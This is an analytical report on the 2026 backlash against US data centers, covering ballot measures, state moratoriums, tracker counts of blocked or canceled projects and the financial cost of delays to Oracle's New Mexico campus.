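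Some councils passed general rules without a public vote. In September, Mattoon, Illinois, halted new data centers larger than 21,780 square feet, or half an acre, in the city and up to 1.5 miles outside it (City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). The moratorium covers buildings far smaller than a hyperscale data center.

The number of public votes on data centers grew quickly in 2026. In the spring, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures in four states. By August 11, Ballotpedia (2026) had counted eight certified measures and 17 potential ones, and voters had decided four, choosing tighter limits each time. Forty-one measures were on the ballot on November 3.

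### The 41 votes of November 3

Voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of the 41 contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Some of the measures would have helped data centers if they had passed.

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Ban most or only large data centers | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
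| Halt development for six months | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Add zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Passed |
| Advise officials against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advise officials in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Allow or advance development at particular sites | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Failed |
| Add a review for large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

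Twenty of the measures were bans or moratoriums. Nine were advisory, so officials can ignore them. Mahoney (2026) overstated the results in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by writing that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Counts also differ slightly. Redbud Consulting listed 45 measures. Trapnell described five of Ohio's bans as outright, while Ballotpedia counted three, probably because it classed bans with narrow exceptions as partial.

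Some of the new rules apply only to large projects. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote on redeveloping a former General Motors plant if the project costs more than $450 million. These rules let a data center go ahead if the developer can persuade voters, which may be harder than persuading the city council.

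Mahoney reported that 77% of voters on the local measures sided against data centers. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, and residents are most likely to organize one where they expect to win, so the towns that voted may have been more hostile than average. But an NBC News exit poll found that 76% of voters nationwide would oppose a data center in their community, which makes the towns look fairly typical. The exit poll may overstate opposition, since Rasmussen's poll two weeks later found 57%.

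A city's ban applies only within city limits. Project Blue went ahead just outside Tucson after the city refused to annex its site, and a developer shut out of an Ohio city could look for land in the surrounding county. Adams County, Ohio, addressed that problem by approving zoning for unincorporated areas, where a data center will now need land zoned for a compatible use. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, also scheduled votes for December.

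### Why Harwood voted the other way

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people outside Fargo, rejected a measure on large industrial projects by 325 to 105. It would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved such a project, Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Several headlines described the result as a vote in favor of data centers, but the question was narrower, and the measure would not have affected the data center already under construction there.

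That data center, built by Applied Digital for Oracle, prompted the measure. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025, and residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, according to *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* (Rogelberg, 2026). Michael Swartz, a software developer from Harwood, helped found the group Voices of Harwood and spent a year campaigning for tighter rules.

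Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because it also covered other businesses and, in his view, would have cost too much for a city of that size. The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against it. Swartz also objected to the ballot summary, which he said officials had rewritten to make the proposal sound more burdensome. He told the Minot Daily News that he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

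The breadth of Harwood's measure can't fully explain the result, because Grove City's rule also covers other kinds of development and passed. Its mildness can't either, since voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a modest rule that developers seeking certain tax incentives must give financial guarantees. Harwood differed in that a data center was already on the way and the vote could not affect it, and the mayor and chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. With 430 votes cast in one town, we can't tell which mattered more. The result is poor evidence that people in Harwood like data centers, because the vote was not on that question.

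### What supporting a data center does to a candidate

In January 2026, Americans were slightly more likely to support than oppose a candidate who favored building data centers. By October, POLITICO found that they were more likely to oppose such a candidate. 41% of respondents were less likely to back a Republican who supported a nearby data center, and 39% were less likely to back a Democrat who did, so supporting a data center seems to hurt both parties about equally.

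Opposing a local data center seems to help Democratic candidates more than Republican ones. In the same poll, 47% were more likely to support a Democrat who opposed one, and 36% were more likely to support a Republican who did. Part of the 11-point difference may come from respondents who would favor any Democrat that year. Voters may also find a Republican's opposition harder to believe, since the share who saw Republicans as the party more in favor of data centers rose from 38% in January to nearly half in October.

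These answers measure what people think they would do, and 46% did not know where their own House candidate stood. Candidates can't lose many votes over a position that voters haven't heard about, so campaigns tried to inform them. In the closest House, Senate and governor's races, 579 ads mentioned data centers, nearly all negatively, and Democrats ran almost 80% of those ads.

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, and people asked about a single issue often agree that it mattered, so the true influence was probably smaller.

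The Texas results show how hard it is to separate the effect of data centers from other influences on an election. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of construction, and James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. But Democrats also gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide, adding seats in 33 states. A swing that large would have hurt Texas Republicans whatever their position on data centers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, noted that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and listed prices, corruption and immigration enforcement among voters' concerns.

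Abbott had also changed sides by then. In November 2025 he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development," and within a year he was halting permits. In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers endorsed a pause on construction in August but lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who supported a local moratorium. Both men lost despite changing their positions, but the changes also left voters with less difference between the candidates on the issue. Comparing the swing in counties with and without a proposed data center would better test how much the issue mattered.

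Votes and data centers are more closely linked in Georgia, where voters elect the officials who regulate electricity. Utility bills became a central issue in 2025, when Democrats won two of the five seats on the Public Service Commission. They won a third in November 2026 and now control the commission for the first time since 1996. The new majority can affect data centers directly because it has a say over their power contracts.

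The industry's political spending doesn't seem to have helped it much. A network of groups linked to Leading the Future, a fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the midterms. Its affiliate Build American AI concentrated on Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers".

### New York, Maine and Texas

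Legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict data centers by July 2026, according to Data Center Watch. Most of the bills did not advance. The three states that came closest to a general halt differed in what it would cover and how long it would last.

| State | Who acted | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor, July 14, 2026 | State permits for new data centers above 50 MW | Up to a year |
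| Maine | Legislature, April 2026; the governor vetoed it | New data centers above 20 MW | 18 months |
| Texas | Governor, August 3 and September 21, 2026 | New grid connections, then state environmental permits | Until the state finishes two audits |

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, ordered it with immediate effect so that regulators could write standards on electricity, water and environmental effects. The legislature had passed its own moratorium, but her office said the bill was complex and needed more work, ABC News reported in *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

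New York's policy may not have prevented much construction, because the state had not attracted the biggest hyperscale data centers. Large projects there were seeking more than 12 GW of grid connections, but not all of them were data centers, and developers often apply for more power than they end up using.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's data center moratorium because lawmakers declined to exempt a proposed site in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Maine still ended tax incentives for data centers and set up a council to recommend statewide rules. After the veto, campaigners around the country turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Three of the November moratoriums were in Maine towns, and the governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has called for a statewide pause.

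Texas tightened its restrictions in stages. In June, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulators and its grid operator, ERCOT, to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. On August 3, he announced a moratorium on new grid connections and ordered ERCOT to collect information from developers. On September 21, he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the state water board had finished auditing proposed sites (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The audits cover power and water use, ownership, tax breaks and effects on local communities.

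The commission's permits cover air pollution from gas plants and diesel generators, and stormwater runoff from construction sites. Without them, a developer may be unable to clear land or run its own power supply. The order stopped new permits but not work that already had them, so it was narrower than a ban on construction. Texas sites under construction in November included Stargate Frontier, at 1,820 MW, and Nexus Hubbard, at 6,400 MW and meant mostly for Anthropic.

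The commission even kept processing new permits for a while after the order. Foxhall (2026) reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* that Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes many data center projects, had found at least six stormwater permits approved after the order. The commission replied on October 20 that it had suspended them. Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that Public Citizen and the mapping group FracTracker had counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. An action can be a routine step or a final approval, so the count doesn't mean that 35 data centers were approved.

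Hinojosa wants a moratorium to stay in place until Texas has new laws on property rights, air quality, power and water. Legislators have until their next session ends in mid-2027 to pass them. Democrats won the Texas House but not the Senate, so she would need Republican votes to pass the laws, though she could extend Abbott's pause without those votes.

In other states, the election has mostly produced promises so far. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has also called for a pause, and candidates who wanted moratoriums were ahead in Kansas and Alaska in the days after the vote. Bottoms, Hinojosa and Pingree take office in January. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity, so investors have reason to watch the new governors' first few months.

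### The federal position

President Trump supports building data centers, but local governments control zoning, and his administration has not tried to take that power from them. In July 2025, he ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers. That December, he asked for a federal law to override state AI laws, but the request did not cover state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

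His response to the backlash has mostly been about money. In March 2026, he announced voluntary agreements by technology companies to generate or supply their own electricity. In October, he urged developers to pay communities a "dividend", and wrote that unpopular data centers had become "extremely popular" once the two sides made a financial deal. Congress has done less. In September, the House passed a bill that would only have asked states to consider whether to protect ratepayers from the cost of data centers, and it failed in the Senate.

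### Earlier limits in Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland restricted data centers years before any American state did, mainly because it was running short of power. Data centers used about a fifth of the country's metered electricity by 2023. In 2021, the energy regulator told grid companies to favor projects outside congested areas and projects that could supply their own power, and the grid operator, EirGrid, stopped offering new connections around Dublin, with no change expected until 2028. In December 2025, the regulator replaced that approach with a national policy that, in principle, allows new connections around Dublin again. New data centers must provide generation or storage that matches their demand, on site or nearby, and must eventually meet 80% of their yearly use with new Irish renewable power.

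The Dutch restrictions followed a dispute much more like the American ones. In December 2021, the town council of Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, approved a Meta data center on 166 hectares (410 acres) of farmland. Opposition spread from the town to the national parliament, and in February 2022 the government froze approvals of new data centers of that size for nine months. The next month, a local party that opposed the project made large gains in Zeewolde's council election, and Meta suspended its plans, which it gave up that summer. National planning rules now bar new data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and draw 70 MW or more, except in two northern areas that already had such sites.

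## How much construction has opposition actually stopped?

The most widely quoted figures for data center projects blocked or delayed by opposition come from Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covered two years, up to early 2025. Officials had refused, or developers had withdrawn, $18 billion of those projects, and the other $46 billion worth were delayed. Later reports gave larger totals for shorter periods, usually without separating blocked projects from delayed ones.

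| Period | Projects | Announced value, blocked and delayed together |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | – | $64 billion |
| April–June 2025 | – | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | about $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The 2025 values come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* and *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, and the number of projects that year comes from Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) covers the second. The periods overlap, so adding up the rows would count some projects twice.

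A single quarter's dollar total is a poor guide to the trend, because a few very large projects can dominate it. The second quarter of 2025 made up 63% of that year's total, and one campus at Hyperion's current price would add $50 billion to any quarter. Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) claimed in its headline that setbacks in the first quarter of 2026 had already exceeded those of the previous year, which is true of the number of projects but not of their value. By the end of June, 2026 had passed the 2025 total on both measures, with 120 projects worth $198 billion, assuming that no project appears in both quarters.

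### How a project gets into the count

Data Center Watch counts projects that stopped or slowed down "amid" organized local opposition, moratoriums and lawsuits, but those projects may have had other causes for delay or cancellation. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew plans for a 250 MW data center after protests and petitions, but the developer blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, Rogelberg reported. Deciding whether to count such a case requires judgment. Data Center Watch acknowledges that regulation, the availability of power and an aging grid also delay projects. Its dollar total for 2025 includes only projects whose value is public.

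"Delayed" is an even looser category because a project counts at its full announced price whether it is held up for two months or three years. The total therefore doesn't measure how much construction time the industry lost.

News reports often drop the word "delayed". Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) has "successfully blocked" in its headline but "blocked or delayed" in its text. Blocked projects made up only 28% of the value in the early 2025 summary, which counted the two separately. Reports can also change the cause. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor's blog post, attributed the original $64 billion to 54 local moratoriums, whereas Data Center Watch had attributed it to opposition from residents and activist groups.

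A blocked project may still go ahead. Developers have begun suing to revive projects that local governments refused, and have won some of those disputes, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). Saline Township dropped its refusal within five weeks, so a tracker could have listed the same project as blocked one month and approved the next.

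Announced values also overstate what developers would have built, because much of the price is for chips and other equipment that can go elsewhere. Developers also often announce many projects at once to find out which will get permits and power fastest, according to Latitude Media (2026). A developer that needs one site and proposes three will cancel two of them even if nobody objects. If residents are protesting at those two, a count of projects lost to opposition can include both.

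A dollar total will also understate how many proposals opponents have fought if it leaves out projects that don't disclose their planned investment. Only about 60% of data center projects disclose it, and early-stage projects, which are the most likely to fail, are the least likely to do so.

Data Center Watch sells its reports. The one for the second quarter of 2025 cost $2,500, and the list of individual projects for early 2026 is in a paid edition. Its most likely customers are companies and investors worried about opposition, which gives it a commercial reason to present opposition as large and growing. The totals may still be right, but people who haven't paid can't check which projects they include.

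### Outright cancellations

Heatmap Pro counts cancellations separately, which makes its figures easier to interpret. It tracks public officials, regulatory filings and local media. It found two cancellations over local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 GW of power, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Fortune reported more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026.

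These numbers allow a rough check on Data Center Watch. If the two trackers were following the same disputes, about half of the 48 projects blocked or delayed in 2025 had been canceled, compared with a little over a quarter of the 75 from early 2026. The share is lower for the newer disputes, as expected, since they had had less time to end.

By October 2026, developers had canceled at least $260 billion of data center projects that year after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of that came in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. Heatmap Pro considers the figure an undercount because some projects don't disclose their investment. The figure also leaves out some projects stalled by state moratoriums, such as the one in Texas.

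Heatmap also found that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were canceled. Roughly $1 trillion of investment faced sustained or meaningful opposition, and the share canceled by value seems closer to a quarter. Smaller projects may be easier to defeat, or disputes over the largest ones may take longer to finish.

Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects that community opposition had stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. Relae valued them at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap Pro's $130 billion. One or two very large projects that only Heatmap Pro included could account for most of the gap. Local governments formally denied seven of the projects Relae counted and stopped four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other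 five (McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*). Both trackers show a steep rise in cancellations.

Other counts are much smaller:

- The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, had identified four cancellations by late February 2026, with another four projects unlikely to go ahead (Smolaks (2026), in *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*).
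- Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, had nine cancellations in its worldwide database at about the same time. Heatmap Pro had counted 31 in the United States alone in 2024 and 2025.

Sightline tracks only publicly announced projects above 50 MW, which explains part of that difference. A tracker that includes every proposal to reach a planning agenda will count many more cancellations, and many of those proposals had little chance of being built.

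### Power, equipment and money

Opposition is one of several reasons data centers open late or not at all. Sightline Climate (2026), now called Currence, estimated in February that 30% to 50% of the capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. Wang (2026) explained in *Data center outlook* that developers planned to open at least 16 GW across about 140 projects, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, and data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was delayed.

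Sightline listed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as causes, without estimating how much each contributed. The 30% to 50% therefore includes the effects of transformer shortages and can't be attributed to opposition alone. Wang, who wrote the outlook, called community resistance "a true material driver of attrition", but found delays far more common than cancellations. She also told Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead, so some of the delayed projects in every count are probably unannounced cancellations.

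The estimate is also a forecast from February. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated it in late July with the same pipeline and construction figures, so the later article adds no evidence about what happened in the first half of the year.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a rival forecast, rejects Sightline's estimate. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argued that Sightline's list is weighted toward large, speculative announcements, which are the most likely to be delayed. Using satellite images, they found that the two largest hyperscale cloud providers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, the amount Sightline attributed to the whole country. Over six months, their own forecast of what hyperscale providers would build for themselves in North America by the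 end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for leased data centers had changed by less than 5%.

Sources other than Sightline also report that power and equipment are scarce. Introl put the wait for power transformers at 128 to 144 weeks, or about two and a half years, and for switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits) at 45 to 80 weeks. The International Energy Agency warned that outdated grids could delay up to 20% of planned data center growth, according to Callaway Climate Insights' *A new obstacle to the AI data center rush*.

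Companies also drop projects for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI and Oracle gave up a plan to expand a Texas site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW because of disagreements over financing and OpenAI's changing demand forecasts (Powerstack (2026)). The lost 0.8 GW equals about a sixth of the capacity that Heatmap Pro counted as canceled because of local opposition in 2025. Meta showed interest in the space almost immediately, so the capacity may still be built.

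In February 2026, Clark and Halsey considered the grid a bigger obstacle than local opposition and expected developers to find ways around hostile towns. They noted that the Navy was seeking bids for data centers on its bases and that Goochland County, Virginia, had created a technology zone to avoid fights over approvals. They also described Texas as a fast-growing state with no cancellations. But by August, the governor of Texas had stopped new grid connections for data centers, largely in response to public anger.

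Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how hard it can be to separate opposition from other causes of delay. Its developer, STACK Infrastructure, planned to generate power from gas on site instead of using the grid. That required air permits. The state received about 7,155 public comments on them, then ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months. Oracle switched from turbines to cleaner fuel cells, but the fuel cells needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. A tracker could fairly record the cause of the delay as power supply, permitting or local opposition.

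### What share of the buildout is that?

Heatmap Pro's figure of 4.7 GW for 2025 is the best measure of capacity lost to opposition in a single year, because chip prices affect gigawatt totals less than dollar totals.

| Comparison | Size | 4.7 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers announced worldwide since 2024 (Sightline) | 190 GW | 2.5% |
| Forecast US data center demand in 2035 (BloombergNEF) | 106 GW | 4.4% |
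| Capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 (Sightline) | 16 GW | 29% |
| US capacity under construction at the end of 2025 (CBRE) | 6 GW | 78% |

The calculation assumes that the canceled projects would have used all the power requested for them and that Heatmap Pro missed none, although Heatmap Pro describes 4.7 GW as a minimum. The first and third rows also divide American cancellations by worldwide totals, which makes the shares too small. The share in the last row is probably too large, because Introl took its figure from CBRE, a real estate firm, and SemiAnalysis's satellite count suggests the true total was much higher.

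The first row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, since most canceled projects were still plans. In *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, Currence founders Zou and Taylor estimated that developers will never build roughly half of the capacity announced in the United States. Halving the pipeline to 95 GW doubles the canceled share to about 5%. But the cancellations need to be discounted too, and if half of those projects would have failed without any opposition, the share goes back to 2.5%.

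The last row still gives an upper limit. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that a record of nearly 6 GW of large data centers opened worldwide in 2025. If every canceled project had been real and none had moved elsewhere, opponents would have stopped the equivalent of about 80% of the capacity that opened that year.

Heatmap Pro's 2026 total is in dollars, so converting it to gigawatts requires a price per gigawatt. Meta's Hyperion, at $50 billion for 5 GW, works out to $10 billion per gigawatt. The cancellations Heatmap Pro counted for 2025 were worth less than $130 billion and came to at least 4.7 GW, which puts their price below $28 billion per gigawatt. At $10 billion to $28 billion per gigawatt, the $260 billion canceled by October 2026 comes to between 9 and 26 GW, or 5% to 14% of the announced 190 GW. That range is too wide to support a precise claim, but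 even the low end, reached in only nine months, is twice the 2025 figure.

### Is opposition a binding limit?

Construction has grown despite the cancellations, which suggests that opposition is not yet limiting how much companies build overall. CBRE's count of capacity under construction fell from 6.35 GW to 5.99 GW during 2025, the first drop since 2020, but reached a record by the middle of 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that construction starts were still rising sharply despite cancellations and moratoriums.

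Company spending also rose. In May 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's raised its spending forecast for six large cloud companies to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027, Fortune reported. Heatmap compared its $260 billion of cancellations with more than $800 billion of expected technology spending that year. The comparison doesn't show that opponents stopped about a third of the spending, because the spending figure is for one year and includes servers and sites abroad, while each canceled project would have spread its cost over several years. Some of those projects also had no cloud company behind them.

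Knuhtsen and colleagues make the most detailed case that opposition isn't limiting construction. They argue that there are far too many early-stage projects, so losing some of them doesn't reduce how much gets built. In April, the Texas grid operator was reviewing requests for more than 410 GW of large connections, most of them for data centers, in a state whose record demand is about 85 GW. Most of those projects can't be built even if nobody opposes them. On this account, the projects that opponents defeat at the rezoning stage usually have no equipment on order and no agreement with a utility, and opponents rarely stop a project that has its financing. Moratoriums also tend to cover places where little construction was planned. Maine, whose legislature passed a statewide halt, had less than 5 MW planned.

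That argument is strong for 2026 and weaker for later years. SemiAnalysis estimates that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, and it already expects most early-stage projects to be finished in 2028 or later. Its forecast for the end of 2026 would therefore hardly change even if opponents were blocking much of the capacity due in 2029. The analysis also dates from June, before New York's moratorium, the Texas orders and the $130 billion of cancellations in the third quarter. A surplus of proposals protects the industry only if refusals are scattered, because the industry loses many of its backup sites at once when a state the size of Texas stops issuing permits.

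The case that opposition limits construction starts from the shortage of data centers. Vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 even with record construction, and CBRE now lists local approval beside power and fiber connections among the limits on new supply. With so little spare capacity, a year's delay leaves a customer without the space it needs. The power shortage exposes developers to more opposition, because it sends them to rural counties that have no data centers or leads them to build gas plants, pipelines and substations that need their own permits.

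The pace of opposition also supports this case. TechSpot reported that in the second quarter of 2026, blocked and delayed projects amounted to more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch had begun tracking. If half of those are eventually canceled, as Heatmap Pro's data suggest, opponents would be defeating about a quarter of new large projects. That estimate is probably too high, because a group that tracks opposition is more likely to notice a project once people are fighting it.

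Some lost projects never appear in any count, because local governments have started to restrict data centers before anyone applies to build one. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, halted new data centers in June for 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 without a specific proposal before it (Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026)). If such rules deter a developer from buying a land option, there is no canceled project to count.

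Opposition has probably had little effect on how much capacity opens in 2026, because most of that capacity was approved before the backlash grew. It is much more likely to limit what opens from about 2028. The size of that effect depends on whether companies build the canceled capacity elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, promised to look for another site nearby when it left Caledonia. The published totals include the sites companies lost but not the replacements they found or the months they spent looking.

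## What does lost public trust cost cloud companies and their investors?

Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is the clearest example of who pays when a contested data center runs late, because much of its financing is publicly known. The campus, known as Project Jupiter, is central to a $300 billion contract under which Oracle will supply OpenAI with computing power. About 20 banks lent roughly $18 billion for it, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Blue Owl, the asset manager that also owns most of Meta's Hyperion campus, has about $3 billion in the project and owns its developer, STACK Infrastructure.

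Oracle supplied neither sum, but its promise to rent the campus made the loans possible. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is financed the same way. Blue Owl invested about $3 billion there and raised roughly $10 billion in debt, with Oracle's 15-year lease as security, according to *Oracle's $10B Michigan data center faces funding uncertainty* (Construction Owners). The banks are relying much more on Oracle's rent than on the resale value of a half-built campus.

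Residents have fought Oracle's Project Jupiter data center since at least 2025, and their objections reached its investors through permit decisions. In the spring of 2026, the New Mexico State Land Office, which an elected commissioner runs, denied five applications connected with the project, ConstructConnect reported. Even after Oracle switched from gas turbines to fuel cells, the Land Office in July rejected the 17-mile gas pipeline that the fuel cells needed, citing water use, carbon emissions and how little revenue the state would get (Oladimeji (2026), in *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*).

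In September, Oracle sent Blue Owl's developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations when something beyond its control prevents it from meeting them. Oracle can't end the lease under any circumstances, according to an unnamed source quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Oracle wants to delay payments if the campus misses its 2028 opening. The notice may fail because Oracle was responsible for securing the power. Blue Owl could also argue that anyone signing in 2025 should have expected trouble with permits.

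### What a 12-month delay would cost

Suppose Jupiter opens a year late, after the builders have spent the whole $21 billion. Oracle says the project remains on schedule, but SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029, so a delay of about a year is realistic.

The biggest unavoidable cost is interest, which Oracle has to pay. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists interest rates on this year's loans for AI hardware, from 7% for a loan backed by a contract with Meta to 16.9% for Fermi, a much weaker borrower. At 7%, a year's interest on $18 billion is $1.26 billion. A construction loan backed by a long lease may have a lower rate, and each percentage point changes the annual interest by $180 million.

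Oracle also pays Blue Owl a return on its $3 billion, at 9% a year during development and about 11% once the campus is finished. The lower rate comes to $270 million a year. If the force majeure notice holds, Blue Owl starts receiving the higher rate a year later and gets about $60 million less in that year. It still receives the higher rate for the full period it was promised.

| Effect of a 12-month delay | Size | Who bears it |
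|---|---|---|
| Interest on $18 billion at 7% | $1.26 billion | Oracle |
| Development-stage rent on $3 billion at 9% | $270 million | Oracle |
| Higher rent that starts a year late | $60 million | Blue Owl if the notice holds, otherwise Oracle |
| Loss of value in chips, if they have already arrived | $8–9 billion | Oracle or whoever owns the chips |
| Fall in the market price of the loans | $1.6–2.0 billion | Banks that sell |

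Interest and development-stage rent together come to $1.53 billion, or about $29 million a week. Oracle would have owed similar sums in a year when the campus was open, but it would also have had computing to sell. Without those sales, its shareholders bear the expense. The loss would be larger if OpenAI bought its computing elsewhere in the meantime, because Oracle would lose OpenAI's payments and still owe the rent.

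The chips could cost more than everything else in the table. Google spends about $65 on machines for every $35 on buildings, and at that ratio a $21 billion campus would hold about $39 billion of equipment. Most of the equipment loans on Cape Fear Advisors' list run for 4.5 to 4.75 years, which suggests that lenders expect chips to lose more than a fifth of their value each year. But a company loses this money only if the chips arrive and can't be switched on. Oracle learned of its power problem about two years before the planned opening, which leaves time to postpone orders or install the machines somewhere else.

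Some costs have no published price. A data center on the grid often owes its utility a minimum payment for reserved power, even if it uses none. Jupiter's equivalent is 2.5 GW of fuel cells that can't run without gas. Contracts also set deadlines for delivering space to the customer and meeting lenders' conditions, and a project can miss them for reasons unrelated to its neighbors. In *AI data center force majeure litigation*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel warns clients that a site with land, permits, power and financing may still be late because memory chips are scarce.

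Money already spent in the county is a cost of lost trust only if the project is canceled. Oracle (2026) reports that by July 2026 it had paid 80% of the $50 million it promised for local water infrastructure, and that the project had produced nearly $80 million in state and county taxes.

The same method gives a rough figure for other sites. Jupiter's $21 billion works out to $8.4 million per megawatt if it pays for all 2.5 GW, though it may pay for less. In December 2025, Semafor described the Michigan data center that Oracle will rent in Saline Township as a $10 billion, 1 GW facility, or $10 million per megawatt. Its latest price is $16 million per megawatt. At the two Saline Township prices, a 100 MW data center costs $1 billion to $1.6 billion, so a year's delay after the money is spent costs $70 million to $112 million in interest at 7%.

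A year's delay before construction costs far less than one during construction, because the developer has borrowed almost nothing yet. Most projects that opponents defeat are at that early stage, so the total value of canceled projects is a very poor guide to what investors lost.

### Have share prices and borrowing costs moved?

Jupiter's lenders lost money on paper before Oracle sent its notice. On September 18, 2026, banks in the lending group were privately quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to TMTPost's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, a Chinese report whose headline attributes the pressure on the debt to local opposition. Healthy loans trade close to their full value. On $18 billion of loans, that discount is $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion, more than a year's interest. Banks that keep the loans until Oracle repays them in full lose nothing, but the arrangers had planned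 to sell much of the debt to other investors.

The news of the notice then reached investors who had nothing to do with New Mexico. Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, reported what happened on September 24:

- The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose.
- Spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for taking risk, jumped on notes financing other data centers that Oracle would rent. They had partly recovered by the end of the day.
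- Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar.

Oracle's shares also fell about 4% that day, BNN Bloomberg reported.

The bond price is the weakest evidence of the four. A 30-year bond can trade far below face value because interest rates have risen or because the company has borrowed heavily since issuing it, as Oracle has. Its net debt, including leases, rose from nearly $78 billion to about $105 billion in the year to November 2025, and its total lease commitments rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in three months, according to Construction Owners. The price moves on the day are better evidence, but investors were reacting to a late project and an anxious tenant as well as to the opposition that helped cause the delay.

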